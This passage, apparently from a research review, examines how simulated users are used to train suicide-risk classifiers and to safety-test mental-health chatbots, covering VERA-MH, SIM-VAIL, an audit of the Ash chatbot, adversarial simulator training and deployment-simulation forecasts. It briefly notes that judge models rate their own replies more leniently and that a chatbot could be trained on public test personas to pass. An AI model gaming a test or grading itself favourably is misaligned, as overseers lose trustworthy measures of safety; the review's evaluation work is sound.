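| Naive Bayes | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | not reported | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| BETO (a Spanish version of BERT) | not reported | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Labelling all 374 patients as suicidal would score about 0.49. Training on real data alone did no better, and training on synthetic data alone did worse with every classifier. The only large improvement was the support vector machine's score of 0.67, but this fell to 0.53 under the final procedure, when the classifier recognised only one of the 11 patients without suicidal behaviour.

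That procedure may have contributed to the failure. The team kept all 11 real non-suicidal records for testing, so every non-suicidal example in the training data was synthetic, while many of the suicidal ones were real. A classifier could do well in training by treating text that looked real as suicidal. With only 11 such records in the test, though, chance could also explain much of the difference between the scores.

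The real answers may also have contained too little information for any training data to help. Common words in the suicidal patients' answers included *alegre* (happy) and *bien* (fine). Five specialists who judged 20 of the real texts without any other information scored only 0.29 and recognised 13% of the suicidal cases. GPT-4o was given the diagnosis before it wrote each answer, and may have made it easier to recognise than in real answers.

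#### Where synthetic text helped

The clinical communication survey singles out a study in which synthetic data did help classify medication questions from online forums. A few such questions are critical, for example because they describe a dangerous combination of drugs. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 real questions, and GPT-4.1 wrote additional critical ones for the training set. Adding the synthetic questions raised a GPT-4.1 classifier's macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.85 on real questions it had not been trained on.

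Adding synthetic examples only to the risky class could have taught the classifier to recognise GPT-4.1's style instead of danger. Every test question was real, so this would have lowered the score, and any such effect must have been smaller than the benefit of the added examples. The real critical questions in the training data probably also limited the effect. The Spanish study had no real examples of its rare class in the final training data, and a developer who has never collected a real crisis conversation would be in the same position.

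Other studies also report benefits from adding synthetic text to real text. *GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) improved classifiers of harmful text on two benchmarks by generating extra examples, including unusual cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that synthetic posts on selected topics helped detect suicidal thoughts, but leaves open how well this applies to other populations and platforms. Neither study shows how a classifier performs when trained only on simulated conversations. *BARRED* (2026) notes that earlier work on safety classifiers mostly mixed synthetic examples with curated datasets, and names a lack of diversity as one of two basic obstacles to training without curated data.

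#### Human decoys

Errors of this kind also occur when people do the acting. In online grooming, an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. Researchers have trained grooming detectors mainly on chats with decoys, who are adults posing as children. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on sting operations may not generalise correctly to real victims' chats. A companion paper, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), compared chats involving real victims, police officers and decoys. The classifiers' performance varied with the amount of coded language, which differed between the three groups.

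None of these studies trained a suicide-risk classifier on chatbot users played by a language model and then tested it on conversations with real people in crisis. MindGuard came fairly close, but the people in its test set were psychologists playing patients.

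## What a safety test with simulated users can and cannot show

Developers also use simulated users to test finished chatbots. Unrealistic users can make the test score misleading without making the chatbot itself worse, and a developer who trusts the score may release a system that fails real people. The published descriptions of two recent tests, VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL, are detailed enough to show how each test gets from personas to scores.

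### How VERA-MH scores a chatbot

VERA-MH's recommended test runs each of its 100 personas twice, for a total of 200 conversations. A judge model then rates the chatbot on five dimensions: whether it detects possible suicide risk, asks about that risk, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI, for example by encouraging users to rely on people instead of on it.

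The judge gives one of four ratings on each dimension. The best is "best practice", the worst is "high potential for harm", and a middle rating covers flawed replies that are unlikely to hurt anyone. The judge chooses "not relevant" when the dimension doesn't apply. It answers questions about possible faults one at a time, starting with the most serious. The first fault it finds decides the rating, and a chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds none. In early versions, the judge received all the criteria at once, and Belli and colleagues couldn't tell why it chose a particular rating. Asking the questions one at a time lets developers see which fault lowered the score.

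With two judge models, the test produces about 2,000 ratings. Belli and colleagues report them as percentages for each dimension and don't combine them into one score. They leave out "not relevant" ratings when calculating how often the chatbot did well or badly.

That rule affects users who hide suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot notices possible risk but the user denies having such thoughts, guidance to human care is rated "not relevant". A chatbot that accepts the denial and moves on is not marked down on that dimension, even though such denials are common.

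VERA-MH also scores only the text of the chatbot's replies. It leaves out pop-up warnings, handovers to staff and any memory of earlier conversations, so the finished product may be safer or less safe than the score suggests.

### SIM-VAIL and its risk floor

SIM-VAIL's simulated users try to make the chatbot fail. Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief or getting its permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which produced 810 conversations.

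Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was given a description of the character and told to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without directly asking for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures related to mental health risk, including overall concerning behaviour.

Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their behaviour also became more concerning as conversations went on, which a test of single messages would miss. Scores were lower for simulated users who were psychologically healthy but had the same six intentions. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

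In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 for concerning behaviour with a safer one, then let the conversation continue from there. The chatbot's next five replies were less concerning on average than those in an otherwise identical conversation that kept the original reply.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "clinically meaningful risk floor", because 30 simulated users can't represent the full variety of real patients. The term makes sense for kinds of failure, since the chatbots have at least the faults that SIM-VAIL found and real users may encounter others.

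The results don't set a minimum for how often chatbots fail in real use, because users who are trying to cause a failure will probably see more failures than ordinary users do. If a chatbot failed in 20% of SIM-VAIL conversations, it could still fail in far fewer than 20% of conversations with real users. Weilnhammer and colleagues blur the difference between these two rates when they say that even a modest risk floor per conversation has large consequences across millions of users.

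### Validating the judge and validating the users

Both teams asked clinicians to check the scoring. This tests whether the judge rates a chatbot's conduct as clinicians would, but not whether the simulated users behave like real ones.

For VERA-MH, Bentley had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, three per conversation. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. Agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81 for GPT-4o as the judge and 0.77 to 0.82 for three other models. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and had trained together on the rating form, so outside clinicians might agree less.

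Even with this level of agreement, the judges missed some serious faults. They matched 82 to 90 of the 106 ratings of "high potential for harm" given by the clinicians' majority, depending on the model. GPT-4o also agreed less with the clinicians when simulated users disclosed little than when they disclosed a lot. The groups were small, but if the pattern is real, the scoring is least reliable for the users whose risk is hardest to detect.

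For SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The judge's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' scores correlated with each other at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another doctor, but this is a low standard because the doctors agreed so little.

The correlation of 0.49 may understate how well the judge performed. If the doctors disagreed only because individual ratings are noisy, the earlier formula for unreliable scores implies a correlation of at least 0.49/√0.41, or about 0.77, between the judge and the average of many doctors. That would be respectable, but none of the 27 doctors reported being a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team scored 270 whole conversations, and their agreement with the judge was 0.73. Microsoft, which makes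 the Copilot chatbot, paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the researchers. Copilot was not tested.

The evidence that the simulated users resemble real ones is much weaker, and is mostly ratings of how realistic they seemed. Clinicians in Bentley's study gave average realism ratings of 3.43 out of 5 for how the users presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. The clinicians complained most often that the users repeated themselves, and the developers have since given the users a memory of what they have already said. SIM-VAIL's exchanges received higher realism ratings, but neither team showed raters real chatbot conversations for comparison.

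Belli and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such ratings because clinicians may compare simulated users with therapy clients, whereas people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Bentley says it is not yet known whether VERA-MH's results carry over to real conversations and outcomes.

### Patients that hide an agent's mistakes

An experiment in *The Average Patient* shows how much a test result can depend on the simulated patients. The researchers tested an assessment agent, which combined the automated interviewer described earlier with a model that rated PHQ-9 symptoms from the transcript. Some simulated patients had only a severity label, and others expressed the PHQ-9 answers of a real survey respondent.

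The agent placed 42% to 61% of the simulated patients with real answers in the correct severity band, depending on which model played them, compared with 20% to 26% of those with only a label. The agent was the same in both cases, so the change in patients roughly halved its measured accuracy.

The agent's score is low because simulated patients tend to be sicker than their labels. It rated 99% to 100% of the patients labelled mild, moderate or moderately severe as more severe than their labels, so it was right only about those labelled severe. If the four labels are equally common, that gives a score of 25%.

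The graduate students who read some of the transcripts had the same difficulty, placing 56% of the patients with real answers in the correct band but only 35% of those with a label. A developer who saw only the agent's low score might try to fix the agent when the main problem was the mismatch between the patients and their labels.

The labelled patients could also make a useless agent look good. Suppose an agent reports that every patient has every symptom. The patients with real answers lacked 18.8% of the first eight PHQ-9 symptoms, so this agent would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for the agent the researchers tested. But the labelled patients were rated as lacking at most 0.3% of these symptoms, so both agents would get nearly every symptom right with them, and their scores would not show which agent was better.

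The researchers tested only their own agent, whose fixed script covered every symptom. More generally, no test can show whether a system recognises when a symptom is absent if every patient in the test has it.

### Simulated users compared with 1,298 people

To test whether simulated users predict how people will fare with a chatbot, researchers need to give both the same task. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this for everyday medical decisions in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Their 1,298 UK participants imagined themselves in scenarios written by doctors, such as having symptoms of pneumonia or gallstones. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named any medical conditions they thought relevant.

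Most participants talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants who had a chatbot. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in total.

| Who answered | Correct course of action | Named a relevant condition |
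|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People with a chatbot | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

A developer who tested the chatbots only with simulated users would have expected much better results than real people achieved. People using the chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and did worse at naming relevant conditions.

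Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots still named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all the human conversations, but many people didn't include it in their answer. GPT-4o was told that the patient it played had no medical knowledge, but it probably still used its own medical knowledge to decide what to mention and which suggestion to accept.

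The simulated users were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the correct course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

Overestimates would be easier to correct if simulated users struggled with the same scenarios as people. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's scores on each scenario from simulated users' scores. For choosing a course of action, the slope was 0.20 to 0.33, depending on the chatbot. When simulated users scored ten percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored two to three points higher on average. The slope may understate how well simulated users' scores ranked the scenarios by difficulty, because their all-or-nothing results spread the scores from 0% to 100%, which flattens the line.

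That explanation doesn't account for the results on naming relevant conditions, where the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01. The simulated users' scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, the estimates are imprecise, so a modest relationship is still possible.

The participants were not ill, so this is another comparison between language models and people playing patients. Real patients would also be worried or in pain. All the models date from 2024, and a newer model might play users better. But the results are consistent with Naous and colleagues' finding that an assistant scored higher when an overly cooperative model played the user.

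### Auditing 20,000 real conversations

An ecological audit avoids unrealistic users by checking a deployed system on a sample of its real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash this way. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from the company.

The researchers first ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four published benchmarks. On two of these, nearly every model scored close to 100%, so the results no longer distinguished between them. One contained plainly unsafe requests, and the other contained attempts to obtain self-harm or suicide methods over several messages. On a third benchmark, with prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, the share of harmful replies ranged from 6.2% for Ash to 52% for GPT-5.1. A model can therefore pass one safety test and do badly on another that covers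 similar subjects.

For the audit, the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can offer crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier, trained on real usage data, can trigger a banner that displays them.

A language model judge read every conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifier had detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot offered crisis resources without the classifier's help. The remaining three users, who had talked about self-injury but not suicide, received none.

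Having two safeguards clearly helped, but the classifier alone missed 80 of 536 real cases, or 15%, even if all 456 of its detections were correct. The true share may be higher. In the random sample of 600 conversations described earlier, 1% involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the same was true of all 20,000, there were about 200 such conversations, and the classifier missed 40% of them. That estimate is very rough because it rests on six cases. Training on real conversations doesn't guarantee that a classifier will catch nearly everyone at risk, and one user's private code shows how hard some cases are to recognise.

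### What the failure rates are rates of

The audit's failure rate depends heavily on which conversations are counted. The table includes the reported rates and some calculated from the reported numbers. A failure is a conversation involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury in which the user received no crisis resources.

| Conversations counted | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 in the audit | 3 | 0.015% |
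| The 800 flagged by the judge | 3 | 0.38% |
| The 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3 | 3.75% |
| The 600 in the random sample | 0 | 0%, with an upper limit of 0.50% |
| The 6 of those 600 that involved risk | 0 | 0%, with an upper limit of 39% |

The 0.38% is low partly because the 800 flagged conversations include at least 264 in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Those users didn't need crisis resources, so their conversations couldn't count as failures. The 3.75% is high because it covers only cases in which the classifier had already failed.

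The first three rates also leave out any failures that the judge didn't flag. Stamatis and colleagues estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained up to about 5.5 failures, including unflagged ones. Their calculation assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a failure as any other risky conversation. But the judge and the chatbot are both language models, so they may miss the same hints.

The random sample doesn't depend on the judge, and all six users in it who needed crisis resources had received them. To see what this implies, suppose the true failure rate is *r*. The chance of finding no failures in *n* randomly chosen conversations is:

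(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large samples, the limit is about 3/*n* (the rule of three), which gives 3/600, or 0.50%.

The upper limit on the failure rate, about 0.5%, is a share of all conversations, and 99% of them involved no risk. A system that never offered crisis resources would fail in only about 1% of conversations. A system within the limit could therefore still fail in up to about half of the conversations where someone was at risk.

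The miss rate among people at risk has to be calculated from the six risky conversations, which puts its upper limit at 39%. The two-sided interval that Stamatis and colleagues use for the judge's sensitivity would raise that limit to 46%. Ash's true miss rate may be far lower, but six cases are too few to show it.

To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 5%, the researchers would need about 60 risky conversations with no failures. If 1% of conversations were risky, they would have to read around 6,000 randomly chosen ones to find that many. An upper limit of 1% would require reading about 30,000.

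Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be too small to include rare kinds of failure, and that users who share their data may differ from those who don't. The transcripts are private, so outside researchers can't recheck them. The audit also counted a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared, whether or not they helped. Still, the audit's users were real, so it provides evidence neither VERA-MH nor SIM-VAIL can.

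### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

When a chatbot fails in a simulation, the transcript shows that it can behave badly. A clinician can judge from the transcript whether a real person might write such messages and whether the replies were harmful, without knowing how common such users are.

In Bentley's study, for example, clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 144 of 270 ratings because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. A developer could act on that finding even though the simulated users didn't write very realistically, because the fault would matter with many kinds of real user.

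Some apparent failures are errors in the test. The assessment agent got low marks because the simulated patients didn't match their labels. In Bentley's study, the most common disagreement between the GPT-4o judge and a clinician was that the judge's rating was high potential for harm and the clinician's was best practice. People can often spot such errors by reading the transcripts, but they can't work out the failure rate for real users that way, because the simulated rate depends on which personas the developers chose and how hard those personas push.

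A pass is weaker evidence because it has to hold for users unlike those in the test. Suppose a chatbot gets through all 180 VERA-MH conversations with at-risk personas without a failure. If these were independent conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate with similar users at about 1.7%. Now suppose that a share *g* of real users at risk behave in ways that none of the simulated users do. The test provides no information about these users, so the chatbot could fail all of them:

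upper limit = (1 − *g*) × 3/*n* + *g*

If *g* is 10%, the upper limit is 11.5%. Running 100 times as many conversations with the same personas would lower it only to about 10%, because they would still leave out the users those personas don't represent. Even the 1.7% is too low, because simulated patients resemble one another, so 180 conversations with them provide less information than 180 with different people.

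A pass can also depend on which models run the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour in SIM-VAIL, almost the best possible score, when Claude models played the users and judged the conversations. When GPT-5 did both, the score rose to 1.9, which was still better than the next-best chatbot's 3.02 in the original test. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that judge models rated their own replies as less concerning than other judges did.

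If an earlier version of a chatbot failed with certain personas and the new version passes, the developer has probably made progress on the fault those personas exposed. But VERA-MH's personas are public and don't change between tests, so a developer could train a chatbot specifically to do well with them. Comparing chatbots under the same conditions is safer than relying on their absolute scores, as it is when schools test clinicians with SPs.

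What a pass shows also depends on what made the test difficult. A chatbot that stays safe with SIM-VAIL's simulated users has withstood more pressure than most real users would apply. This is good evidence that it can resist being talked into something harmful, but much weaker evidence that it will notice a user who says "I'm fine, just tired" and changes the subject.

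## Ways to make simulated users closer to real ones

The easiest way to make a portrayal more convincing is to give the performer better instructions. A randomised trial tested this with people, and *The Average Patient* tested it with language models. Other methods use more information from real people, which improves portrayals more but poses a greater risk to their privacy.

### Detailed role scripts

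Ay-Bryson had 59 students play a depressed patient in two ten-minute sessions with the same therapist. For the first session, everyone had a short script describing the patient's circumstances and low mood. Before the second, 29 randomly chosen students spent 15 minutes reading a detailed script, while the other 30 read an unrelated text about machine learning. The detailed script added a daily routine, body language and typical remarks. It also explained how to react when the therapist suggested an activity, usually by saying that the patient had already tried it and couldn't manage it.

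Two student raters, who didn't know which session came first, scored the performances on the Potsdam authenticity scale, which runs from 0 to 3. The average rose from 1.32 to 2.31 with the detailed script and from 1.38 to 1.49 without it. The therapist in the sessions, who didn't know which script each student had, gave similar scores. A licensed therapist who rated only the second sessions saw a smaller difference (2.39 compared with 2.02), and the students' self-ratings showed no difference. Students with acting experience did no better than the others.

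The scale partly measures how well students followed the script. Four of its ten items concern posture, facial expression, gestures and way of speaking, and the script included instructions to hang their heads, look sad, avoid long eye contact and speak slowly and quietly. Those instructions wouldn't help in a text chat. The trial also included no real patients, and all 29 students received the same script, which probably made them more alike. A developer who copied the method would need a different script for each simulated patient.

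### Changing the prompt

A persona tells a language model whom to play, as a role script tells an actor. *The Average Patient* tested several ways of improving personas on seven models, using the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The table shows the median model's results. Diversity is given as a percentage of the diversity among real people with the same total scores. The last column is the AUC of a classifier that separates simulated answers from real ones, so lower is better. For two samples of real people from different years, the AUC was 0.54.

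| What the model received | Diversity | "Not at all" answers | AUC, simulated or real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line persona with a severity | 16% | 0.0% | 0.81 |
| The same, with a reminder that people differ | 29% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| The same, with a biography | 23% | 0.0% | 0.80 |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% | 0.2% | 0.69 |
| Five real answer sheets | 48% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
| TalkDep personas | 41% | 0.0% | 0.86 |
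| CACTUS personas | 39% | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| Real people | 100% | 9.9% | – |

The reminder was that most people with depression have some of the listed problems "not at all", and that the model should answer as one specific person. With this reminder, the models varied their answers more but still almost never chose "not at all". Biographies with a name, age, occupation and source of stress helped even less.

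Giving the models the five answer sheets from real people in the intended severity band helped most. It also raised the share of total scores in that band from 39% to 83%. This fits the information budget, because the sheets gave the models some information about symptoms. Even so, the best model reached only 57% of the diversity among real people. None of the 52 configurations the researchers tried did better, including larger models and models that reasoned before answering.

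The published personas increased diversity but made the answers easier to distinguish from real ones. This may be partly because the models followed the descriptions too literally. With TalkDep's three mildest personas, the models reported the key symptoms listed in the descriptions and few others, and rated 99% to 100% of the symptoms they reported as occurring "several days". Real people with the same totals gave that rating to 78% to 83% of theirs.

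### Real and sampled symptom profiles

A developer can give a model a patient's symptoms instead of asking it to invent them. The researchers took PHQ-9 answers from real survey respondents, 20 for each severity band, and gave each person's answers to a model as private background. The prompt listed how often the person had each of the nine symptoms and included an instruction never to recite the list. The model then answered the interviewer's questions in its own words.

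The interview transcripts largely reflected the original profiles. When another model rated the symptoms from the transcripts, its ratings had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.83 with the original answers, which means they accounted for about half to two thirds of the variation in those answers.

Some of the lost variation came from mild symptoms that sounded worse in conversation. When a profile gave a symptom as "several days", the model rater scored it too high in 91% of cases. Five graduate students who read 64 of the transcripts also scored these symptoms too high in 75% of cases, so the simulated patients' wording must also have exaggerated them. A developer could check for this by having people rate a sample of transcripts and comparing their ratings with the profiles.

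Where privacy rules prevent the use of individual answers, a statistical model can produce artificial profiles. The researchers fitted a graded response model, which assumes that each person has a single level of severity, θ (theta). The chance that this person gives answer *j* or higher to item *k* is:

P(X<sub>k</sub> ≥ j | θ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a<sub>k</sub>(θ − b<sub>kj</sub>)</sup>)

a<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly the item reflects severity, and b<sub>kj</sub> is the severity at which half of people give that answer or a higher one. To make a profile, a program draws a random θ, draws each of the nine answers separately, and keeps the profile if the total falls in the intended band. The profiles were as varied as real people's answers, and interviews based on them recovered a similar share of the variation.

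This method's weakness is that it draws each answer separately. Two symptoms can go together in these profiles only because both become more common with severity, so the statistical model omits any other link, such as the one between sleep problems and tiredness. On a measure of similarity to the national pattern, where 1 is a perfect match, 20,000 sampled profiles scored 0.40, lower than much smaller samples of real people.

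Random noise has the same weakness in a more severe form. Suppose two symptoms each have a variance of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.1, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Independent noise with variance *n* makes each symptom more variable but leaves the covariance unchanged:

correlation with noise = 0.1 / (0.2 + *n*)

If *n* is 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.125. This is why the correlations between simulated patients' symptoms became less like those in real people after the researchers added noise. Raising the temperature, the usual setting for a model's randomness, hardly changed how many symptoms GPT-4o-mini's patients reported, so it isn't an easy fix either.

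A symptom profile, whether real or sampled, also doesn't include how someone writes, argues or avoids a question, so a simulator needs real conversations to learn these habits.

### Training a simulator against a discriminator

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, had access to such conversations from Ash, the mental health chatbot whose audit the previous section described. Their method sets two models against each other. The simulator writes the user's messages, and the discriminator tries to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The training runs as follows:

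1. Train a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to predict users' next messages in up to 160,000 real sessions. It receives the user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session it has to imitate.
2. Have this simulator take part in new sessions with a chatbot.
3. Train the discriminator on equal numbers of real and simulated sessions. After each user message, it estimates the probability *p* that the session is real.
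4. Score every simulated message by how much it changed the log odds of being real:

   score = ln(*p*<sub>after</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>after</sub>)) − ln(*p*<sub>before</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>before</sub>))

A message that lowers *p* from 50% to 20%, for example, scores −1.39.
5. Generate eight alternative messages at the points with the highest and lowest scores. Pair a message that scores above zero with one that scores below zero.
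6. Train the simulator to prefer the better message in each pair, then return to step 2 and train a new discriminator.

Zhu and colleagues went through this loop three times. They then tested whether each version of the simulator could predict how often 14 chatbots would fail with real users. GPT-5 searched both real and simulated sessions for more than 35 kinds of problem, from repetitive questions to failures to follow the crisis protocol. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real failure rates, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the mix of problems is the same in both kinds of session.

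| Simulator | Correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted only | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3, trained on real sessions | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After one round against a discriminator | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Training on real sessions brought the overall failure rate close to the real one. Real users met a problem in 3.02% of the chatbot's messages, the trained simulators in 3.07% to 3.31%, and the prompted ones in 0.98% to 2.54%. But with this training alone, the correlation was lower than for the same model with only a prompt. It improved with the rounds of training against the discriminator.

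These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 chatbots. The 95% confidence interval for 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, and the one for 0.53 runs from about 0 to 0.83. Zhu and colleagues also identified the best round using the same 14 chatbots, which makes that round's result look somewhat better than it would on new chatbots.

Training also made the simulators' behaviour more realistic. About 15% of real users' messages contained "change talk", such as committing to a healthy action, compared with roughly 40% of the prompted models' messages. Real users were aggressive towards the chatbot in about 0.5% of messages, while the users GPT-4o simulated almost never were. The trained simulators came close to both real rates. These rates describe Ash's users in general, and people at risk may be more or less hostile.

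A second test was less successful than Zhu and colleagues suggest. Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, had changed three of its chatbots to reduce problems. The simulator trained only on real sessions predicted that the change would significantly increase problems in all three. With real users, problems increased significantly in one chatbot and insignificantly in another, and decreased slightly in the third. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the three trends as consistent. Six of the seven authors work for Slingshot AI, and outsiders can't check the results because the conversations are private.

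### What a fooled discriminator can miss

The discriminator's final performance, which Zhu and colleagues call "near-random", was close to chance only at the start of a session. Even for the versions of the simulated user that were hardest to detect, it was right about 53% of the time after the first turn and 87% to 90% of the time by the twenty-fifth. Over whole sessions, it was right about three quarters of the time.

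A discriminator that could only guess would not prove that the simulated users were representative either. Suppose a simulator reproduces every kind of user perfectly except for a share *g* of real users, whom it leaves out. On equal numbers of real and simulated sessions, the best possible discriminator recognises the missing kind as real, and can do no better than call everything else simulated. Its accuracy is:

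accuracy = 1/2 + *g*/2

Suppose a simulator omits the 1% of users who are at risk but otherwise matches real users. Given equal numbers of real and simulated users, a classifier that judges them one at a time could tell them apart with at most 50.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The simulator would pass almost perfectly while omitting everyone the safety test is about. Human raters who judge one portrayal at a time would also miss the omission.

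In Zhu and colleagues' system, the main protection against such gaps is the context from real users. If the developer includes people at risk when choosing those contexts, the simulator has to play them. It may still play them poorly, and the discriminator's overall accuracy would hardly show this, so developers should measure accuracy separately for sessions involving risk.

### Building a client from clinical theory

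PatientAct needs no private conversations. Sabour and colleagues start with a short description of a clinical situation, such as a person's low mood after a setback. They add randomly sampled demographics, a core belief (being unlovable, worthless or helpless) and an attachment style (how the client relates to other people).

A language model then writes a case history using a clinical framework called the 5Ps, which covers the presenting problem, the events that precipitated it, the experiences that predisposed the client to it, the habits that perpetuate it and the strengths that protect the client. The history must therefore include causes as well as symptoms. For example, a client may avoid friends because this brings short-term relief, then become more isolated and feel worse. The model also adds beliefs, triggers and ways of coping, followed by a second check for contradictions.

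GPT-5.4 next divides the history into facts that are always available and memories the client guards. Each memory has a minimum level of trust, a list of topics that make it relevant and a flag if the topic would make the client uncomfortable. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, and each reply from the therapist can change it by 0.25 or 0.5. A childhood memory that requires 3.5 would therefore stay hidden until the therapist had given at least two very good replies or four slightly good ones.

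If the therapist asks too early, the system signals to the simulated client that the topic is sensitive without revealing the memory. The client may then give minimal answers, change the subject or push back. A model can't show signs of hiding a secret it hasn't received, but the signal partly solves this problem by letting the client react when a question comes close to one.

Human raters gave lower scores when Sabour and colleagues removed parts of this design. Without the trust requirement, the rating for how naturally clients opened up fell from 4.15 to 3.22 out of 5. When the model received the whole history in its prompt, the rating for how authentically clients resisted the therapist fell from 3.82 to 2.78. Controlling what the model could see evidently worked better than instructing it to be reserved.

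Developers can use clinical theory to explain how one person's problems fit together, but not to estimate how common each combination is. Sabour and colleagues used published prevalence figures for some traits and gave the three core beliefs equal probability. They note that nobody has yet studied whether their more realistic clients make training or testing more effective.

### Starting from real conversations

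A developer can also keep a real user's words and replace only the chatbot's reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts for the newer model and compared them with its rates after release.

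OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. When a rate changed by at least that factor between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts.

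For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, which should be easier to fix than differences between users. OpenAI also warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

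Each test ends after one reply, so it can't show whether a user would feel reassured, argue or leave. The earlier part of the conversation also reflects the older model's behaviour. Anthropic deliberately uses the older model's influence in a test of its Claude models. It takes real conversations in which users talked about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles, some of which an older Claude model handled badly, and has a newer model continue them from the middle. As Anthropic points out, this measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, but it provides little evidence of how often conversations go wrong in the first place.

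Real conversations are simpler to use for a safety classifier, because it can classify the user's messages as they are and nobody has to generate a new reply. But someone still has to label the messages, and the people who wrote them have to agree to have them read.

### Privacy and consent

OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and it automatically removed names and other identifiers. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect users, but they can also remove the behaviour a safety team most needs to see, because someone who wants to talk privately about suicide has a good reason to choose a Temporary Chat.

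Anthropic's conversations came from people who shared them through a feedback button. Doing so is more deliberate than leaving a setting switched on, but it selects people who had an opinion about a reply and were able to give it. In both cases, a user may have agreed to data sharing without imagining that it would cover a conversation about self-harm. Asking separately about sensitive conversations would give clearer consent but probably a smaller, less representative sample.

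Removing identifiers doesn't make a life story anonymous, because a relative may still recognise the writer from an unusual job, a dead sibling and a small town. Wang, Keedy and colleagues found in their comparison that people in counselling reveal a good deal about themselves in passing. A developer can change such details before using a conversation, but this may also change what made it informative.

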